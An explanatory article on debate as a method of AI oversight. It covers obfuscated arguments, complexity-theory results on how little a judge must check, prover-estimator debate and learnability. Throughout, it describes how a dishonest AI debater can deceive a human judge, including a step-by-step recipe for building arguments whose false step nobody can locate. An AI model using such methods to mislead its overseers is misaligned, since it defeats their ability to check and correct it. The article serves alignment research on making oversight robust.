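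Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that dishonest debaters could often create obfuscated arguments, in which each step looks sound but the conclusion is false, and that no change to the rules had stopped them. Neither debater knows which steps are false, so nobody, including the debater who made the argument, can point to the flaw. A deliberate trap is different because a skilled opponent can expose it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. An equally skilled lawyer on the other side could have pointed the legislators to those phrases.

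Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes, which are extremely hard to find. The debaters are asked whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows that it is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The proof's two steps are that a lemma (a preliminary result) is true and that the lemma implies the test is never wrong about such numbers.

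The dishonest debater says no. They pick a number X that a factor seems equally likely to fall above or below, then claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which one, and to keep doing so as the dishonest debater divides the range further. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that they can't tell which.

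Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If the honest debater can convince the judge of that, the judge has good reason to expect that an opponent would have found any error in the proof, but no reason to expect anyone to have found the factors. The proof is also short enough to check in full. A judge could learn to reject arguments that depend on factoring large numbers, but Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates much harder to recognise. They add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

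### How to build one

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing much about the truth. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of these two claims.

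For example, suppose somebody wants to prove that Paris is in Spain, and a coin that nobody has seen lies under a cup. They make two claims: the coin shows heads, and if the coin shows heads, then Paris is in Spain. Exactly one of these is false. If the coin shows tails, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. If the coin shows heads, the second claim is false. Everybody knows that the argument fails, but nobody can say which claim is false.

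No judge would be fooled by this, because a coin has nothing to do with Paris. The recipe therefore needs a subclaim that is relevant to the question and sounds like something an honest debater would say. In physics, it might be a claim about the pressure at some point in a pipe.

Repeating the step lowers the chance that any given claim is the false one. Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that a debater can split each of the two claims again, using a new statement that is 50 per cent likely to be true, to produce four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. One is false, and as far as either debater knows, each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

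An argument can contain several errors that go undetected. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count exactly over a short stretch but only estimate over a long one. The dishonest debater adds 16 to the true total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, then the quarters, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and if the excess has been divided into 16 errors of one each, at most 16 pieces are wrong. An honest debater who has to guess at every split will end on a wrong piece no more than 1.6 per cent of the time.

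### What the judge sees

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them false, and the judge checks 20 at random. The judge has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false step, and would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Checking a few steps and finding them sound is therefore almost no evidence that the whole argument is sound. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to have one false step would, after 20 clean checks, be 50.5 per cent confident that it was flawless.

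Debate was meant to make such searches unnecessary, but an opponent who doesn't know where the error is can only guess at each fork. In a tree with ten forks between the top and each of its 1,024 leaves, guessing leads to the false leaf in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

The judge could reject every long argument in which nobody can rule out an error, but would then reject many honest ones too. A conclusion that needs 30 independent steps, each 99 per cent certain, is only about 74 per cent certain. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.65 per cent sure of each step.

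Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of two honest arguments from the physics debates, one about icebergs and one about another puzzle. With less than half of the tree written out, there were already around 30 claims. Among the claims at the ends of branches, the debaters disagreed most about one that the honest debater considered practically certain and the dishonest one gave a probability of 96 per cent. Even this small a difference can matter, because if 30 independent steps each had a probability of 96 per cent, the conclusion would have a probability of only 29 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a layperson would often have to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

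The judge faces nearly the same situation whether the argument is honest or not, because almost every step the judge checks is correct even when the argument is dishonest. In both cases, the argument is complicated and depends on every step being right. One debater says that an error is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other says that there is probably an error somewhere but cannot show where.

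Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. The steps in a dishonest argument are not the debater's reasons for believing the conclusion, but this may also be true of an honest argument. An honest expert may have relied on a shortcut that a layperson would not accept, and then has to construct a longer argument without it. Length and complexity are not reliable signs either, because the honest arguments were also long and complex.

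### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose it if it were wrong. This is possible when the argument is small enough for random checks to find a single false step, or when it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless many steps are false. If a conclusion is wrong only when 100 of the argument's 1,000 steps are false, 20 random checks would find at least one of those false steps about 88 per cent of the time.

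An argument too large for any person to read can still be small in this sense, because AIs can do much of the checking. Its size matters relative to the computation available during training. But if there is enough computation to check every step, an elaborate debate is hardly necessary, because both debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check them for errors.

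The original hope for debate was to avoid writing out the full explanation of an AI's answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that solves a problem in relatively few steps, each of which would take many more steps to explain to a person. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and each needs 1,000 steps of explanation, the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, the AI would write out its own 1,000 steps, the opponent would dispute one, and the AI would explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the opponent knows that one of the AI's steps is false and doesn't know which, it may have to ask for an explanation of every step, which would again take a million steps.

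How much this matters depends on how many real decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important ones do, but they have not measured this. Adding separate lines of evidence can probably make some honest arguments for a large conclusion more robust. That may not be possible for a plan that works only if every part of a long chain holds.

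### What experts know but cannot show

Experts are often right to be 90 per cent sure of a claim even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano give two reasons. Experts reason with concepts that keep their arguments short, and the same arguments become very long without them. Experts also trust these concepts because of long experience, which they cannot turn into an argument from simpler principles.

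Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says that it is better to approach a problem through the conservation of energy than by adding up all the forces, and the other says the opposite. Neither can prove their view, because each is relying on what worked on past problems. An AI may learn many such habits in training. To defend one in a debate, it could claim that the habit worked well on the first half of its training data and on the second half, and invite the opponent to dispute either claim. But an efficient AI has not kept a record of how the habit did on every example, and neither has its opponent, so they would be arguing about an enormous number of claims without being able to find the false ones.

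Tacit knowledge is hard to split up, which made the French translator worse at translating and also makes the truth harder to defend. The honest debater may know that an argument is wrong, and even recognise its approach as suspicious, but that helps only if they can get a judge who lacks their experience to see why.

For this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano were considering a different method, *imitative generalisation*, in which people judge general rules that an AI has drawn from data, rather than individual arguments. Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand in snow. An ordinary model may learn that snow means husky. In this method, the AI searches for written instructions that help people label the photographs correctly, and people also judge how plausible the instructions are. They would prefer "grey, fluffy and like a wolf" to "has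 snow in it", even if they knew nothing about breeds. Barnes said she knew of no practical version. The main obstacle is finding a form for the instructions that people can understand and that works nearly as well as a large neural network.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification can fail in much the same way, even though it has no dishonest debater. In the discussion of their report, Barnes and Christiano say that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. For example, a person who wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime might ask each of 1,000 assistants whether it has a factor in a different narrow range. "Probably not" is a reasonable answer for each range, since at most two ranges contain a factor. But if the person treats each "probably not" as a definite no, they will wrongly conclude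 that the number is prime.

Two people might split the same question into different trees of subquestions, and only the better split might lead to the right answer. Both trees can look equally sensible at the top level, and finding out which one is right may require going through every subquestion. Training makes this worse because a wrong answer carries over into the next round. An AI that admits when it doesn't know would help, but only if the person knows how to combine many slightly uncertain answers.

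### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, obfuscated arguments can be constructed for every physics question they were studying. They published example trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, they saw no easy way to find the error without looking at every claim.

This shows that skilled people could build such arguments, but not that the arguments would defeat a well-prepared opponent. Barnes told Filan that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The team had devised a number of these arguments, reviewed them and concluded that a debater could get good at making them. She said they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this, and she did not think other people necessarily had to believe it. It was even harder to tell how much obfuscation helped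 in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters had so many other tricks. Later experiments with debate have been too weak to settle the question.

The field may also matter. Barnes could sometimes tell that an argument in mechanics looked odd, for example when it added up forces where using energy would have been simpler. In quantum physics, she would have had no idea what a reasonable approach looked like. A lay judge is in that position in most fields. AIs might also be much better than people at constructing these misleading arguments, or at finding the flaws in them.

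### Hopes of avoiding the problem

Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that they need a particular structure, in which the possible error is spread over many leaves. This structure is easy to create in an argument about the factors of a large number but may be hard to create elsewhere. A false interpretation of a foreign-language text, for instance, might soon contradict itself. If researchers could identify when obfuscation is possible, judges could be suspicious of long arguments in those cases and trust them in others.

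The reply to this comment was less hopeful about mild cases. An AI asked for the best design or plan may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. It then defends a claim that is likely to be false, though nobody can yet say why. But an opponent with a bit more time can often win by finding a better answer. Factoring has no such intermediate answers, because a debater who has searched for a long time without finding a factor has no partial result to present.

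The rules might also take into account whether the debaters are able to find errors. If both could quickly spot a false step in a certain kind of proof, the opponent's failure to name one would count as strong evidence that the proof is sound. The debaters could then argue about whether the proof is of that kind. Barnes and Christiano considered this the obvious next step. But the honest debater's reason for their answer may again be an intuition from experience, which debate handles badly.

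*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test that does not depend on persuading the judge in this way. Suppose an AI claims to know that a number has no factors in any of 1,000 ranges. Its opponent multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a copy of the AI that has not seen the debate. If the copy makes the same claims about the product, the opponent reveals the factors and wins. The copy cannot safely treat the product differently, because it cannot tell it from a number from a real debate.

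The test works only if the opponent can make up problems that look like the real ones and whose answers it secretly has. Some problems are too hard to make up this way. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. If the puzzle is to find a text that produces one fixed number, creating it with a known solution takes as much work as solving it. If the setter can choose the number, they can start with a text, compute its number and ask the solver to find the text. Real problems in science or policy may be of either kind, and nobody has worked out which.

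The copy might also say that it doesn't know. This would count against the original AI only if the two problems were about equally hard, and the researchers had no useful way to define equal difficulty. They soon turned to another protocol, prover-estimator debate. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the second AI estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one.

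## How few checks suffice when the AIs can find every error

Obfuscated arguments succeed because neither debater can find the false step. Computer scientists have also studied debates in which the debaters can find every error, and have proved how little the judge then has to check. Their proofs use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their size.

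### A weak judge and two strong debaters

In the basic model, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time* stands in for the human judge. This means that for a question n bits long, the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The debaters can compute anything, however long it takes.

A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. With help from one AI, the judge can also confirm a yes answer to any question in the class NP, where every yes has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, finding out whether a large number has a factor in a certain range can be very hard, but once the AI names the factor, the judge can check it with one division.

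The judge can settle harder problems when a second AI, Bob, can argue against the first, Alice. The answer is now yes if Alice can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply. Each further round lets the judge settle a class of problems at least as large as the one before. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play covers every problem in *PSPACE*. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

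For example, a debate can do this when the question is how many primes there are below 2^100 (about 10^30). Alice gives a total and a subtotal for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. The judge does nothing harder than addition and subtraction until 100 splits have left a single number, and then checks whether that number is prime.

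Bob's job is difficult because he must know which subtotal is wrong. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of would take roughly 2^50 steps, or a million billion, to count the primes in the full range. A debater who could not do this count would be unable to find the error, just as a debater who could not factor RSA-2048 would be stuck.

Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge alone does not prevent debate from settling very hard questions. How well this applies to human judges depends on what the debaters can do and what the judge has to check.

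### Counting what the judge reads

A polynomial-time judge may still have far too much to do, since n³ steps is a billion for a 1,000-bit question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count how much the judge reads. They define a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, across the question and transcript, that a judge must be able to read so that the honest debater always has a way to win.

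These proofs rely mainly on *cross-examination*. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In the physics debates, cross-examination meant questioning a saved copy of the opponent. Both versions make a debater commit to an answer before knowing which part the opponent will attack.

The computation is a circuit of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 for the question and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. If she wrote 0 for an AND gate with two inputs of 1, she loses. Where a gate takes an input directly from the question, the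 judge reads that input from the question itself.

If every gate's value followed from its inputs, the final output would be right. A wrong output therefore means that Alice has made an error somewhere, and Bob can win by pointing to it. If she has made no error, he has nothing to point to. (If her own values lead to an output of 1, Bob points to the last gate and wins.)

For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For 2^20 gates (about a million), that limit is 23 bits, with 20 for the gate's number and three for the values. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

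Under cross-examination, the judge has to read only 23 bits because Alice must first write down a million values. In an alternative method, the debaters start at the final gate and work backwards, choosing one input at each layer until they reach a bit of the question. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, this debate is only about 1,000 bits long, but the judge may have to read 1,001 bits.

### The same method for harder problems

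Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that *PSPACE/poly* contains exactly the problems for which the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. This class extends PSPACE by letting the algorithm use a set of hints of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length.

The proof that logarithmic reading is enough starts with a debate of the 2018 kind, in which the judge reads the whole transcript and carries out a long procedure to decide who won. That procedure is itself a computation, so Alice can write out all its steps and Bob can point to an error in one of them. A new judge then checks only that step.

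The proof in the other direction relies on the small number of places a judge can look. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^ℓ places to look across all possible debates. If ℓ grows logarithmically, this number grows only polynomially. The debaters can then leave out the rounds that the judge would never read, and the hints can be a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do.

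Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. Their theorem doesn't support a figure this low in general. Twenty bits is roughly the minimum when every bit of the question matters, because the judge must be able to read any of the million bits. The maximum depends on how much work the original judge had to do. If that judge's procedure needs n² gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, the maximum is 43 bits, and if it needs n³ gates, 63 bits. These are still very small numbers. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would lower the minimum by at most three bits, even if one verdict in three could be wrong.

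It would also be hard to prove that an easily computed problem needs many more bits than this minimum. Proving that a problem needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would show that it has no circuit with fewer than 8n gates, but the best lower limit proved for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n. The proof would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, a separate field.

### What a count of bits leaves out

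Debate query complexity does not include the length of the transcript or the work of finding the error. For a circuit of a million gates, Bob can find the error by redoing the calculation and comparing his values with Alice's, which any computer can do. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, every known method of finding the error takes exponential time. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if they did not.

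Counting bits can also make a human judge's work look harder or easier than it is. The 20 bits that identify a gate are just an address, like a page number, and a person would see only the one disputed line. But anyone can check an AND gate, whereas deciding whether a medical trial has a serious flaw may take an expert several hours, and experts may disagree.

The judge must also know the correct circuit in advance. No such circuit exists for deciding which transit system a city should build, so neither debater could show that a step in the other's reasoning broke an agreed rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to include questions about human values. But they do establish that a very large number of parts need not overwhelm the judge if everybody agrees on how the parts fit together and the opponent can find the wrong one.

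### Debaters with limited computing time

An earlier protocol brings debate closer to what real AIs could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest debater to run in polynomial time and the judge to do much less work than that. The term *doubly-efficient* refers to these two limits. The dishonest debater can still use unlimited computation.

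They also include human judgement in the model, as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how. Older theorems show that a single AI can convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but they require an exact mathematical definition of the task and do not hold when some steps depend on a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why with a case in which the result depends on every answer from the black box being right. With a single AI, the judge would have to check all of those answers. With an opposing AI that can find any wrong answer, the judge needs to check only the one it points out.

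In the 2023 protocol, Alice carries out a set of instructions and writes down everything she does, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement. Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong. The judge then checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a developer cannot rely on reading a sample of the pages. Having experts read every contract produced in training would be far too expensive. In the debate, a person sees only a few sentences, however long the contract is. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than doing the work once.

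The debaters predict human answers from what they have learned, and the judge sends only the disputed question to people. People are consulted this way only during training. Once the system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate but nobody judges the debate, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree about a step

Most human judgements are not a clear yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a researcher who asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, but people may disagree about whether a given study has one.

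Alice therefore predicts the share of people who would say yes. Suppose she leaves out a study and gives a probability of three-quarters that a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob doesn't object, the two AIs together generate a random number that neither can control, which determines the answer Alice uses for the rest of the work.

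The number of human answers needed does not depend on the length of the work, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how much the final result changes when the human answers change. If K is 1, shifting the probability of each answer by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by no more than about one point. Even then, the constants in the published proof imply about 20 million answers to a single disputed question.

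A practical version could surely use fewer answers. But even with K at 1, the judge has to measure, to within 1/600, the share of people who agree. On a question that divides opinion, ordinary sampling would still need tens of thousands of answers to do that. If K is larger, the advantage over checking everything can disappear, and for work of a million steps it does so by the time K reaches about 1,000. The protocol therefore needs a form of *stability*, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot overturn the conclusion.

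### The full argument still has to exist

The 2023 theorems apply only if Alice can write out her whole argument in steps that a person with enough time could check in full, though nobody has to read all of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems than later protocols.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that AI reasoning should have a version in human steps like these, even where that may seem impossible, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations. Under a widely held assumption about computers, that version should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own. But even a polynomial increase can make the argument too long to write out, and expanding only the disputed parts brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

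The judge must also be right about the one step that Bob chooses. Suppose people would misjudge one step in 10,000. In a correct argument of a million steps, a dishonest Bob could win by attacking any of about 100 steps. He needs to find only one of them, so a low average error rate offers little protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

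Chen and colleagues criticise debate in general for assuming that the two AIs have equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, and that one of them is truthful. The assumption of equal abilities matters less here, because the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computation. But the honest debater must still be able to predict human answers and check every step of the transcript. The theorem shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but it doesn't make either AI honest, so developers have to hope that training leads the AIs to find that strategy.

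### Whether training would find the winning strategy

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theory should concentrate on this question of learning. Earlier proofs assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from the judge's rulings.

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that future AIs will surpass people mainly through raw computing power. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems efficiently, let alone those in PSPACE. When an AI does well on such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that arise in nature. If so, a theory that assumes all-powerful debaters leaves out the main source of the AI's advantage.

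In their model, two debaters face a series of questions. For each question, the Proposer gives an answer and defends it, and the Responder argues against it. The judge then rules on which answer the debate supports. The debaters know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

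The usual aim of winning as many debates as possible can fail in this setting. A Responder that plans for the worst case must assume that the Proposer always has an unbeatable argument. By that standard, all the Responder's strategies are equally good, including one that never exposes a false answer. In one example, debaters trained to this standard can be wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, however long training lasts. If the Responder instead tries to avoid only the losses it could have prevented, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

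Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which opposing debaters with this better aim may still be wrong half the time, while two debaters working together to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. The researchers define the *debate learning dimension* as the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case if they do not use randomness. If this dimension is infinite, no such debaters can guarantee a limit on their mistakes.

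Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training AIs to cooperate. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of giving true answers, and the original reason for making AIs compete was that developers could not assume that AIs would have this goal. Developers also cannot reward the AIs directly for making fewer mistakes, because nobody knows the true answers to the questions that matter.

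Lechner and colleagues' results on unreliable judges are a more direct concern for human oversight. In ordinary online learning, a program is shown the correct label after each guess. If a small share of those labels are wrong, the program's error rate can still eventually fall to about that share. In debate, wrong rulings can do more damage. For some problems on which the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong rulings lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In one simple example, the expected number of mistakes stays below nine if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in an average of 100 out of 1,000 rounds, the debaters can expect at least 150 wrong answers, whatever strategy they use. The researchers built these cases to show what can go wrong, and they have not measured how often real training resembles them.

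## How many checks are needed when the AIs cannot find every error

A debate that follows one branch works only if the opponent can find the wrong step. Two newer protocols remove this requirement. In *prover-estimator debate*, the second AI only has to estimate how likely each step is to be right. In a protocol from October 2026, the second AI picks the steps to check at random. Both protocols favour arguments that still hold when a few steps are wrong, and the later one includes a formula for the number of checks an argument needs.

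### Putting a probability on each subclaim

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the first protocol in plain language. Alice, the prover, answers a question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely her answer is to be right. The debate then repeats three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true. One estimate may depend on another, so he can say that B is unlikely if A is true.
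3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

The scoring tests whether Bob contradicts himself. Suppose he gives a 60 per cent probability to the claim that a drug does not harm the kidneys. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims about particular trials. If Bob's estimates for the subclaims together imply 80 per cent for the original claim, Alice gains 20 points and Bob loses 20. If they imply 50 per cent, she loses 10 and he gains 10. She can also accept his original estimate, and then neither scores.

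In the last round, the human judge answers one small question, whether the remaining subclaim is true, and this verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The comparisons in earlier rounds need only the aggregation rule and some arithmetic.

### Why hiding an error stops paying

The two prime factors of a number like RSA-2048 are too hard to find, but exactly one of them is below the number's square root. One AI, Alice, falsely claims that neither is. She splits the range below the square root into ten parts and claims that each part contains no prime factor. Both AIs know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

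Bob can now say that each part is 90 per cent likely to be empty and that exactly one contains the factor, instead of guessing which part to attack. Alice then has to say which of his estimates is wrong. If she picks a part and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 10 points if the part is empty, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 90 if it contains the factor, so on average she gains nothing. She also averages zero if she says the estimate is too high. If she divides the chosen part into ten again, Bob says each piece is 99 per cent likely to be empty, which is consistent with his earlier 90 per cent, and she is still guessing.

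This also works for less tidy cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare obfuscation to submitting a program as one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where. They prove that Bob always has a strategy that uses computation comparable to Alice's and produces estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

The proof shows that such a strategy exists but gives developers no way to produce it. The construction repeatedly adjusts Bob's estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have over a million, so Alice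 can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

Bob must also know what Alice knows. A commenter on the post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two AIs with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He thought that if the two were similar, letting Bob see Alice's reasoning should stop her from hiding things from him. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could take the argument in directions that Bob could not defend against.

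### What an honest prover needs

A protocol is *sound* if a prover who gives wrong answers cannot do well, and *complete* if a prover who gives right answers can do well. In prover-estimator debate, both properties concern average rewards over many questions. The factor example illustrates soundness. Completeness is harder because an estimator can lie too.

Suppose Alice is right and Bob says her claim is certainly false. She splits the claim into subclaims, Bob gives low probabilities to true ones, and she picks one and says his estimate is too low. At some point, either Bob starts giving accurate estimates or the human judge decides the last subclaim. The probability then jumps up, as Alice predicted, and she gains points. She may have lost points in earlier rounds, when Bob's lies grew worse, so the protocol raises the number of points at stake each round to make this gain outweigh her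 earlier losses.

Bob can make each error smaller by spreading his lie over many subclaims. Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob says that exactly one is false but that he does not know which, so he gives each a 99 per cent probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with his statement that the main claim is false, yet each is off by only one percentage point. The stakes would have to rise a hundredfold from one round to the next for a one-point error to carry the same penalty as the original lie.

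Stability limits how thinly Bob can spread an error across subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a stable argument in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim justifies 95 per cent confidence in the main claim. An argument with three independent subclaims would meet this standard if the main claim required at least two of them to be true, since 90 per cent confidence in each would give about 97 per cent confidence in the main claim. If all three had to be true, that figure would be about 73 per cent.

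In this example, the error shrinks as it moves up the tree, as the original definition of stability required. But Bob's errors can be correlated. If he says there is a 10 per cent chance that all three subclaims are false together, each estimate is off by ten points and so is the conclusion. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original main theorem. Their revised proof allows an error to grow at each level by a factor of up to ρ (rho), and it raises the stakes by the same factor each round. For any claim that its subclaims can overturn, ρ is 1 or more.

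With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake. If she is right on only 60 per cent of questions, Bob can hold her to about 60 per cent of that. Honesty therefore earns a higher reward, but the difference can be tiny. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 of the final stake, and training has to detect differences smaller than that.

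### Useful only when arguments are stable

The proof requires stability for completeness but not for soundness. Without a stable argument, a dishonest Alice still gets almost no reward, but an honest Alice may do no better. In that case, Alice's average reward stays below a known threshold, so the developers can tell that training has failed. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

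That safety depends on how training goes. The theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Developers would approximate this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving considered how to design a working training setup the biggest open question for experiments. They thought following the protocol exactly as written might be too restrictive.

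They also show how to make some arguments stable. If several independent pieces of evidence bear on each question a person would have to judge, a majority vote among them can replace the single judgement. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If nine independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 1,100 cases.

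To use this method safely, developers need to assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the evidence is not independent, the rebuilt argument can lead to a different answer from the original. Neither AI can establish independence just by asking people more questions. According to a calculation in an unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a slight correlation can make ten billion pieces of evidence worth no more than 100 independent ones.

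### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had led the debates in which obfuscated arguments first appeared, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original report with Christiano, and she found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

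The main example in Barnes and Christiano's report set a dishonest argument about the factors of RSA-2048 against an honest one based on a proof about a primality test. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for the dishonest argument. But the honest proof also needs every step to be true, so a lying Bob can claim with little penalty that one step is wrong without saying which, and the honest argument then earns little reward too.

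Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge could already avoid being misled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject some correct arguments too. She still wanted a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would be able to find an error if there were one, as they would in the proof but not among the factors. Judges could then trust some arguments that are both long and fragile.

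Irving agreed. The post already included the caveat that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why the result should not count for more, at least among people who already knew that obfuscation threatened only completeness. Barnes repeated that her original examples remained unsolved. Both sides accept the theorem, but its practical value depends on how often an honest AI can find a stable argument for what it knows, which nobody has measured.

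Barnes saw some grounds for hope. She thought it plausible that her method for building obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim. The honest side in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have offered more independent lines of evidence. Irving hoped to build datasets designed to reveal the problem.

### Checking published papers at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Their example is an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. Alice defends the agent's work, including a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the field's published papers are correct and support it.

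Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If a majority do not support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones are false, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly over a quarter, of picking a false one. With ten such picks, he would find a false claim about 95 per cent of the time.

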